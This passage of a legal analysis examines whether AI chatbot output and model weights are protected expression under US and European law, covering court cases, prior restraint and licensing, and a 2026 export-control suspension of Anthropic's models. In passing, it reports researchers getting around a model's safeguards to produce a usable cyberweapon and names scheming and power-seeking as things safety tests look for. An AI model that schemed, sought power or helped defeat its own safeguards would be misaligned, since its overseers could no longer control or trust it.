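Scholars who oppose First Amendment coverage of AI output mostly start by arguing that it has no speaker. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He fears that strict scrutiny would defeat AI safety laws.

In a 2025 *Stanford Law Review* article, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue for a test they call "speech certainty", under which people speak in the constitutional sense only if they know what they are saying when they say it. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the argument relies on dictionaries from the time of the First Amendment, which defined speech as the outward expression of something already in the speaker's mind. Talking, handwriting and printing pass this test, but a developer who learns what the model wrote only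 when the user does, or never, fails it.

Barthold replies that any rule of this kind would also exclude Pollock's paintings and a library whose staff have not read every book. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court protected a bookseller who may not have known what was in his stock. It struck down a rule that made booksellers liable for obscene books whether or not they knew the contents, because cautious shops would then offer the public less to read. Austin and Levy could answer that every book in the shop had an author who knew what it said. But *Smith* still shows that a law can violate the First Amendment through its effect on readers, which a test about speakers does not measure.

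Atkinson and colleagues require more than certainty. They argue that speech needs a human who intends to convey something, and that this intention requires sentience and self-awareness. If someone accidentally spills paint on a sheet of paper, a police officer can throw it away without raising a free speech issue, but a portrait in the same paint is protected expression. The paper also lists things that models supposedly cannot do, such as making significant innovations. That list is out of date, but the legal argument doesn't depend on it, because a system could invent something without intending to convey anything.

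Defenders of First Amendment coverage answer that courts look for intent mainly when someone claims to speak through conduct, such as burning a flag, and a judge has to separate expression from ordinary behaviour. Words do not normally have to pass that test. Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, made this argument in court when it called its output "pure speech", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The argument is right about words that people write. The dispute is over whether it also holds for words that nobody wrote, a question the older cases had no reason to address.

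The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Atkinson and colleagues accept that a limit on output can affect what users later say, so they reject rational-basis review as too easy for the government to satisfy and propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny. In practice, the camps disagree mainly about content-based laws, to which Atkinson and colleagues' opponents would apply strict scrutiny.

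### What courts have said so far

The first US ruling to address the issue was *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenager died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued Character Technologies. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists product liability and wrongful death among her claims. Such a suit raises a First Amendment question even though no statute is involved, because US courts treat an order to pay damages for speech as a state restriction on that speech. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, citing failed lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons.

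Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". According to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. Courthouse News reported that she had found that language models are not speech, which overstates her decision. The order leaves unclear what users would have a right to receive if the output turned out not to be speech.

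FIRE, a free speech group, urged an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It warned that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades, and complained that Judge Conway had not considered everyone whose rights were at stake. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued the opposite, that judges need a factual record before they can decide the issue. The parties settled, so no court ruled on either argument. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view, and it binds no other court.

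California's SB 976 bars social media platforms from sending minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. In September 2025, a federal appeals court mostly upheld a decision not to block the law (Nelson, 2025, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). TikTok, Meta and Google then brought their own challenges, and in August 2026 the trial judge rejected their request for an injunction. The judge addressed the question that *Moody* had left open and held that the companies had not shown their feeds to be expressive (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

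*A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge described a personalised feed as "merely a mirror" of users' own interests. In the judge's example, a platform shows cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers have a favourable view of cats. A decision to remove posts about self-harm is different because it carries a "moral valence".

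Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that Davila, like several other judges, has turned Barrett's passing question into a rule. Calvert's *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026) adds the objection that minors, as listeners, lose an efficient way to find lawful content. The companies have appealed, and MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused to suspend the law in the meantime.

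If courts uphold the mirror reasoning, it will divide chatbot output too. A companion bot that a company tunes to say whatever keeps users talking looks like the feed, while a model that its developer trains to contradict users when they are wrong looks more like moderation. But each video in a feed is still the speech of whoever made it, even if the platform's ranking is not speech. A chatbot's answer has no other author, so if the developer's claim fails, only the user is left to defend it.

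Another court may soon have to decide whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In a pending Florida case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, October 2026).

### Article 10 and the right to receive

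Article 10 names the freedom to receive information, so European judges do not have to infer a listener's right from old cases about mail and films. Bassini builds the European case for coverage on that wording. Bassini thinks a search for the speaker is likely to fail, because models produce text that their programmers neither wrote nor foresaw. Article 10 also gives its rights to "everyone". The Strasbourg court has extended that word to companies, but the legal scholar Katja de Vries doubts it could include an AI system. Relying on the recipients' right to receive information avoids both problems. A state that limits what a model may produce interferes with that right and has to justify the limit.

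The closest precedent Bassini offers is *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015). Turkey had blocked all of YouTube to keep people from ten web pages. Three law professors complained, and the Strasbourg court accepted them as victims even though the order was not directed at them. It found a violation because the block had no proper basis in law. The case shows that users can sue over a limit on a service they rely on, but people had made the videos on YouTube, so like *Lamont* it does not settle whether the right extends to machine-made content. A 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice is closer to that question. The court held that Google's autocomplete suggestions were the company's own content and could convey meaning. However, the dispute was over Google's liability for suggestions that linked a businessman to fraud, and the court never decided whether free expression covered them.

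A right to receive information can also support regulation. The European Court of Human Rights has said that states must ensure that public broadcasting gives audiences accurate information and a range of opinion. Bassini considers it an open question whether people have a wider right not to be misinformed, which might require states to act against false AI output. US judges, by contrast, use listener rights almost entirely to stop government interference.

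The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, has given more attention to AI as a threat to expression than to the legal status of AI output. Its 2024 treaty on AI calls on states to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, but does not settle whether output is speech. The Council also convened an expert committee to prepare guidance on generative AI and freedom of expression.

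### What turns on the answer

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to produce messages that encourage self-harm. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) believes that the First Amendment covers much AI output and expects such laws to fail strict scrutiny. Lyons stresses that defamation, true threats and incitement would remain unprotected when a chatbot produces them, but most encouragement of self-harm fits none of those categories. Other views of what the First Amendment covers lead to very different results for the same law.

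| View of the output | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Not speech, and users' rights don't matter | Rational basis | Upheld |
| Not speech, but limits on it can affect users' own speech (Atkinson and colleagues) | Weak intermediate scrutiny | Probably upheld |
| Speech (Lyons) | Strict scrutiny | Probably struck down |
| Covered by Article 10 through its recipients (Bassini) | Proportionality | Depends on the law's breadth and the evidence of harm |

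The first three rows could all describe the same US case with the same evidence, because a judge chooses between them by deciding how to classify a language model's output. The European Court of Human Rights would instead ask whether the law also stops a chatbot from helping someone write a novel about suicide, and whether a rule limited to minors would work as well.

Denying coverage in the US would also affect laws that have nothing to do with safety. If output is not speech and users have no right to it, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, and the First Amendment would offer little or no defence. Barthold mainly fears that officials will rewrite what people learn from AI, and the self-harm law's supporters have no reason to want that either. A proportionality court can uphold the self-harm law and strike down the ban on criticism while treating both as limits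 on expression. A US judge who granted full coverage could reach the same two results only if the self-harm law were one of the rare laws that survive strict scrutiny.

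## Whether source code and model weights are protected expression

US courts have not ruled on whether model weights are protected expression, so both sides of the debate argue from older cases about computer code. Those cases mostly depend on who can read the code and what it does when a computer runs it. Weights are only numbers, so a government that wants to stop a company from publishing them can argue that nobody reads them, whereas people can read a chatbot's answers.

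Programmers write source code in a language such as Python, which other programmers can read, criticise and correct. A compiler then translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. Specialists can work out some of what object code does, but few people try. The training process sets a model's weights, so nobody writes them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, puts the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from the weights without running the model or analysing it with other software.

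Weights also differ from object code in that they don't run by themselves. A separate program uses arithmetic to combine them with a prompt and produce an answer, so weights can look like data or like part of a machine, depending on who is describing them.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the US controlled the export of encryption software much as it controlled the export of weapons, and posting code online usually counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, and Bernstein sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit appeals panel held that the First Amendment covered the source code, because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and to check each other's work. They expressed no opinion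 on object code, since nobody had given them evidence of its expressive uses.

The slogan "code is speech" comes from the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), which has no legal force. The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post the code.

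As Post (2000) notes, the export rules covered encryption code on the internet but made an exception for the same code in a printed book. A reader could learn the same things from either, so the rule makes most sense as an attempt to slow down people who wanted to run the code. A book exception would not help an AI company, because a trillion weights, printed a thousand to a page, would fill a billion pages.

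*Junger v. Daley* (2000) went further than *Bernstein*. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code to show students how computers work. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges said a court should consider the code's function when it reviewed the export rules under intermediate scrutiny.

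The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that this reasoning applies to everything, because anything is a good way to convey information about itself. Kicking someone in the shins, he wrote, is an excellent way to communicate the concept of kicking someone in the shins.

### Who the code is for

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered a program that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to follow the signals without thinking. The court did not treat the signals as protected speech, because customers were meant to act on them mechanically.

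Eric Corley, who ran the hacker magazine *2600*, posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that code a programmer addresses to a computer is never speech, that code addressed to an ordinary user sometimes is, and that code addressed to another programmer is speech even in compiled form. Corley still lost. The copyright statute restricted the program because it could decrypt DVDs, regardless of any ideas it might convey to a reader, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

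*Corley* shows that a developer may gain little from establishing that code is protected speech. If the government can convince a judge that a law regulates what code does rather than what it expresses, the law faces only intermediate scrutiny. The court in *Corley* applied that test and upheld an injunction against posting the program.

### The gun files

The latest ruling makes First Amendment coverage harder to establish. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state any digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator, challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*).

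The judges accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. A judge should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The judges rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because a score can't by itself make a machine do anything. They preferred a comparison with aeronautical charts, which an earlier court had likened to a compass and contrasted with a book about mushrooms.

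The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech. Defense Distributed's complaint did not explain which of its files could print a gun or what those files expressed, and the company had turned down a chance to add the details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, because it confirms that code can be speech. That seems optimistic, since a company now has to prove, file by file, that its code is speech.

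Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say that the appeals courts disagree about when the function of code matters. In *Junger*, function affected how strictly a court reviews the law, while in the Third Circuit it can prevent review altogether. They also stress that the files "do not self-execute" and merely store information, and an AI company could say the same of weights. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and by 2 December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

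### Applying the cases to weights

Rozenshtein was responding to a 2024 public comment, led by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Mozilla, that warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. CDT (2024) similarly said in its own submission that the government may need to tailor its policy on open models to First Amendment limits. Rozenshtein thinks this argument extends *Bernstein* to something quite unlike source code. People use weights to make a computer perform inference, the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer, rather than exchanging them to explain ideas to each other. Even if weights are a kind of scientific data about the text they came from, describing that text is not their main use.

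Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, if users have a right to run a model, a limit on weights might violate that right, just as a state could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But most users can run a model through the cloud without the weights. Second, a person might publish weights to protest AI regulation. Intermediate scrutiny would then apply, and the government could still win.

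The argument about cloud access has weakened since 2024. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity in the US. People who can't afford a hosted service, or don't want a company to see their prompts, may depend on them. The claim that nobody can read weights could also become less true with better tools. Rozenshtein's point about what people mainly do with weights is more durable, because most people would still download a model to run it even if researchers could read every number.

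Paradis takes the opposite view, distinguishing instructions from data. The program that runs a model is a set of instructions, which the government can regulate fairly freely. A language model's weights are data that represent a large body of human writing, which the developer selected with care. Copyright law protects the choices made in selecting and arranging a compilation, and *Moody* protects platforms that curate other people's posts. Paradis sees no reason why encoding the collection as numbers should remove its protection, since a CD is also unreadable until a machine decodes it.

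The comparison to a CD is weak because a CD player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, while a model produces new text that may be in none of its training data. The curation argument is better, but the audience in *Moody* could see the posts the platform had chosen. Someone who downloads weights doesn't see the training data and may never know what the developer left out. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development and distribution of language models, but notes that such laws have sometimes survived it in national security cases.

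In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude almost the reverse, that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein* for the claim that object code isn't speech, but the judges left that question open. The Third Circuit's test supports their conclusion better than their reading of *Bernstein* does, because a developer can usually show that researchers read and discuss an algorithm.

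Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, the government will argue that it is regulating their function. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield argue that a limit on sending dangerous weights targets what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. This argument works well for a model that can break into computer systems on its own, but less well for one that is dangerous because it can explain how to make a nerve agent. Corley's program unlocked DVDs, which is not speech, but a language model's main function is to write. A judge who thinks the model's answers are speech could treat a ban on the weights as a ban on those answers and review it as content-based.

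Vagle proposes that any system for licensing model weights include First Amendment protections, because it is unclear whether weights are speech. If they are, courts could strike down a licensing law without those protections as a prior restraint, however strong the case against a particular model. The protections would add some unnecessary delay and paperwork if weights turn out not to be speech, but that seems acceptable provided the procedure is fast enough to stop an upload, which nobody can reverse.

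### Open release under European law

Article 10 protects the means of spreading information as well as the information itself. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), an electronics company wanted to demonstrate a satellite dish at a Zurich trade fair by showing Soviet television. The Swiss authorities refused permission because the Soviet Union had not consented. They argued that the company wanted to sell dishes and had no interest in the programmes. The Strasbourg court held that Article 10 still applied, because restricting the means of receiving information interferes with the right to receive it. The court found that Switzerland had violated Article 10.

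The Pirate Bay case, *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), shows that freedom of expression can cover an activity yet give it little protection. Fredrik Neij and Peter Sunde Kolmisoppi had helped to run a site through which people shared films and music, and Swedish courts sentenced them to prison for assisting copyright infringement. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the convictions interfered with their freedom to impart information, but rejected their complaint without a full hearing. Sweden had a wide margin of appreciation because the shared material was not political, and it also had a duty to protect copyright holders.

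These cases suggest that a developer would not need to show that anyone can read weights, any more than Autronic had to show that anyone could read a satellite dish. Neither the Strasbourg court nor the EU Court of Justice appears to have ruled on weights. The closest case on software is *Engels v. Russia* (2020), in which Russia had made a website owner remove a page about tools for getting round internet blocks. The Strasbourg court compared this to restricting photocopiers because people can copy extremist texts on them. Developers could cite that comparison, but the page only described the tools, and an AI model might help someone design a virus, which a photocopier cannot do.

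The EU's AI Act currently favours open release. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not the weights are public. The Act does not forbid them to publish the weights, but a developer that can control a risk only by keeping the weights on its own servers may be unable to publish them lawfully.

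The EU's dual-use rules require a licence to export listed items, including software, that have both civilian and military uses. Uploading a file for people outside the EU can count as an export. The 2025 list has no entry for model weights. The rules also exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further distribution. It is less clear whether this exemption protects someone who publishes something for the first time.

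A Dutch dispute raised that problem in biology. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and the government said the paper describing it needed an export licence. Fouchier obtained one under protest and sued. A district court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need permission to publish such work.

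A general ban on open release is no longer only theoretical. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that Nvidia organised an industry letter against limits the Trump administration had considered. A ban covering every frontier model would be vulnerable at the necessity step of proportionality review, because the state could test models and block only the dangerous ones. The public would also lose a good deal, which would count against the ban at the balancing step. CDT expects open models to bring many of the benefits of open-source software. A US court applying intermediate scrutiny might also object to the ban's breadth, at least if it followed *McCullen* and asked whether the government had seriously tried something narrower.

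### A ban on one model's weights

A ban on publishing one model's weights is easier to defend. Suppose testers find that a finished model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The government then forbids the company to publish the weights but lets it offer the model on its own servers with safeguards.

A US judge following the Third Circuit would ask what the company means to communicate by uploading the file, and to whom. Evidence that other researchers study the weights to understand how the model works would help the company, while a marketing plan that mentions only people running the model would hurt it. If the First Amendment applies, the judge would then decide whether the government objects to what the weights do or to the instructions the model writes. The ban probably survives if the objection is to function, but if it is to content, the government must satisfy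 strict scrutiny, and the rules on prior restraint add to its burden.

A proportionality court would probably accept that the ban interferes with expression and spend most of its time on the facts. It would ask how good the tests were, and whether the company could irreversibly remove the dangerous knowledge before release. It might ask why university researchers can't have copies under security conditions. The government could answer that one leaked copy would defeat the ban. But the ban stops protecting anyone once people can download an equally capable model from another country.

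## Licensing before release and orders to withdraw a model

A government can punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, or it can stop the release. If the First Amendment covers the model, US courts treat stopping the release as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional, even where they would accept a penalty afterwards. The usual reason is that a penalty follows a trial about something the public has already seen, while a censor can block speech just by withholding approval, and the public may never learn what was blocked.

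### Three attempts to stop publication

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) established the presumption against prior restraint. A Minnesota statute let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and officials used it against a Minneapolis weekly that accused them of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the statute by five votes to four. Anyone the paper had libelled could sue, but a judge could not forbid future issues. Chief Justice Hughes allowed a few exceptions. The one most relevant to AI lets a government stop publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

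In 1971, the Nixon administration asked judges to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Six of the nine justices refused. In a three-paragraph joint opinion, the Court held that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers usually quote the standard from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, in which he asked whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher use it as the test for a "classic" prior restraint, an outright ban on publication.

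In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin thought the government had met that standard. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists. The judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to a nuclear war, a graver harm than wrongly restricting some speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

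*Progressive* is the best US precedent for suppressing dangerous technical knowledge, but Mark and Scher doubt that it would help much with AI. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI when they wrote in September 2025. The evidence is better now that testers can watch a model write a working exploit, but it still shows what a model can do, while Stewart's "surely" standard requires evidence of what will happen.

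### *Freedman*'s safeguards

The law is more forgiving of a licensing system with good procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved it, but convicted Freedman anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure itself was defective, and set out the safeguards that film censorship needs:

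1. **A short fixed period.** Within a brief time set in advance, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the film.
2. **Prompt court review.** A judge must reach a final decision quickly. Until then, the censor may only preserve the existing situation.
3. **The burden on the censor.** The censor, not the exhibitor, must prove that the film is unprotected.

The Court gave some idea of what "brief" means in a 1971 decision about obscene imports. It upheld a customs statute by reading into it a limit of 14 days for officials to start a court case and 60 days for the case to finish.

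Content-neutral permits require fewer procedural safeguards. Chicago required a permit for any large event in its parks, and in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Court held that *Freedman* did not apply. The city only needed standards clear enough to guide its officials and let a court review their decisions. A licence for AI models could resemble the one in *Freedman* or the permit in *Thomas*, depending on whether the safety tests assess what the model writes.

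### How a model licence could survive

Mark and Scher base their proposed licence for AI models on aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear permits. It would cover training, the release of weights and access through the developer's servers. To satisfy the courts, the statute should set clear standards for approval, require a prompt decision, provide for court review and place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government.

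Mark and Scher think judges could treat a licence required before release as content-neutral because safety tests look for conduct, such as scheming or seeking power. Their example of real censorship is DeepSeek's R1, which declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they accept that testers mostly learn what a model does by reading its text, and that training a model to pass can change its answers on unrelated subjects. If a judge applied strict scrutiny for these reasons, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld the ban on material support for terrorists without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect this argument to work better for biological weapons than for loss of human control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

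Mark and Scher want AI developers to show that their models are safe, as drug companies must do for their products. If the evidence on a drug is inconclusive, it stays off the market. *Freedman*, however, puts the burden of proof on the government. A statute could require developers to hand over test results while leaving the agency to prove in court that the model is dangerous. An agency that remained unsure would then have to allow the release, which is the outcome that supporters of licensing most want to avoid.

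Mark and Scher also conclude that only Congress can create the licence. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation in a statute to decide something of great economic or political significance. They find none for AI releases. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his AI order, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

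### The US government's steps in 2026

Congress had passed no such statute by June 2026, when the Trump administration began to control releases by other means. On 2 June, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government voluntary early access to their most capable models. Under the order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", so a public launch may come even later. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers.

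The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is weaker than it seems. The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. On 8 June, Heath (2026) criticised the order in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass judicial accountability.

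The next day, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. A later lawsuit alleges that the company had about 90 minutes to comply (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

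The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, the technique made a cyberweapon usable, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, later told Congress that the letter reflected the government's own evaluation of the risks and that no review by other departments was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

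Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that revealed minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Amazon report included one working demonstration of an exploit, and that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Those tests weaken the case for singling out Fable, but they do not rule out that officials reasonably feared the bypass would expose more. No hearing required either side to prove its account.

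The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and to its own foreign staff without a licence (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

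OpenAI had meanwhile launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. The administration cleared a general launch on 8 July and finished its voluntary framework in early August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Staff from leading AI companies received an overview of the framework at the White House, and it reportedly excludes open models (Techdirt). It was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even what it covered was unclear.

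Critics on both left and right, including the liberal Center for American Progress, say the result amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "de facto involuntary" system of approval. Officials have sometimes talked as if they agreed. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

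### The June letter under *Freedman*

The letter of 12 June had none of *Freedman*'s safeguards. It took effect at once and had no end date. The government did not go to court, and the export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the law people normally use to challenge agency decisions in court. Anthropic had to apply for a licence, although it says the government had given it only verbal evidence against its model. The 1999 *Bernstein* ruling, later withdrawn, found similar faults in the same body of export regulations, which let officials delay an encryption licence indefinitely and gave applicants no meaningful access to a judge.

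The government's best defence is that *Freedman* does not apply. It could argue that it was controlling a hacking capability, not expression, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. It could also point out that the letter let Anthropic keep serving Americans, who lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. That is true, but a deadline of about 90 minutes left the company no time to build a nationality check.

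No court appears to have ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The government can now argue that the case is moot, and Legion can reply that officials should not escape review by stopping something they are free to resume. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports an appeals ruling in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

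A judge might resolve Legion's case without deciding the First Amendment question. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has "released" its technology. Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority is at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology.

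GPT-5.6 is a different case because officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch rather than ordering it to. Informal pressure can also be a prior restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and told them that the police had the lists too. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. OpenAI might have made a similar claim two weeks after the Fable letter, and Kessler's later remark that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" against companies outside the voluntary process would support such a claim. But a company has little reason to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next launch.

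### Prior restraint in Strasbourg and Germany

The European Convention contains no presumption against prior restraint, but the Strasbourg court reads Article 10's clause on licensing broadcasting and cinema enterprises narrowly. In *Informationsverein Lentia v. Austria* (1993), it held that broadcast licensing must still pass the ordinary necessity test, and that Austria's state monopoly failed. The clause also concerns who may run a station, not which programmes people may watch, so even if it extended to software, it would be a weak basis for approving models one at a time.

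*Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) is the Strasbourg counterpart to the Pentagon Papers case. British judges had stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of former intelligence officer Peter Wright. The European Court of Human Rights said that Article 10 permits prior restraints but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny", partly because news loses its value quickly. By 14 votes to 10, it accepted the injunctions up to July 1987. It unanimously found a violation after that date, because by then the book had been published in the United States and the information was no longer secret.

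The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Wingrove v. United Kingdom* (1996), where it let a state refuse to license a single work because of its content. The British film classification board had refused a certificate to Nigel Wingrove's 18-minute video about the erotic visions of St Teresa of Avila because it was probably blasphemous. Nobody could lawfully distribute the video without a certificate. The court found no violation because states have a wide margin of appreciation on matters of religion and morals. A US court would almost certainly decide the case the other way.

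The court is stricter about the legal basis for a block. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), Turkey had blocked all of Google Sites to block one page that allegedly insulted Atatürk, and a student lost access to his own academic website. The court found a violation and required a legal framework that tightly controls a ban's scope and provides effective court review, which is similar to part of what *Freedman* requires.

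Germany's constitutional ban on censorship before publication is absolute, which makes it stricter than the rule in *Freedman* or the Strasbourg court's case law. The ordinary limits on free expression, such as youth protection and general laws, cannot justify a requirement to submit a work for approval. The ban has no emergency exception like the one for troopships in *Near*, and procedural safeguards would not make prior censorship lawful, though they might in the US. A German judge who wanted to uphold a licensing requirement for AI models would therefore have to find that it is not censorship, perhaps because officials test a machine's capabilities and do not approve anyone's opinions. The judge would then be deciding the case by classification, as a US judge would, although Germany is better known for balancing.

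### Duties, and a power to withdraw, in the AI Act

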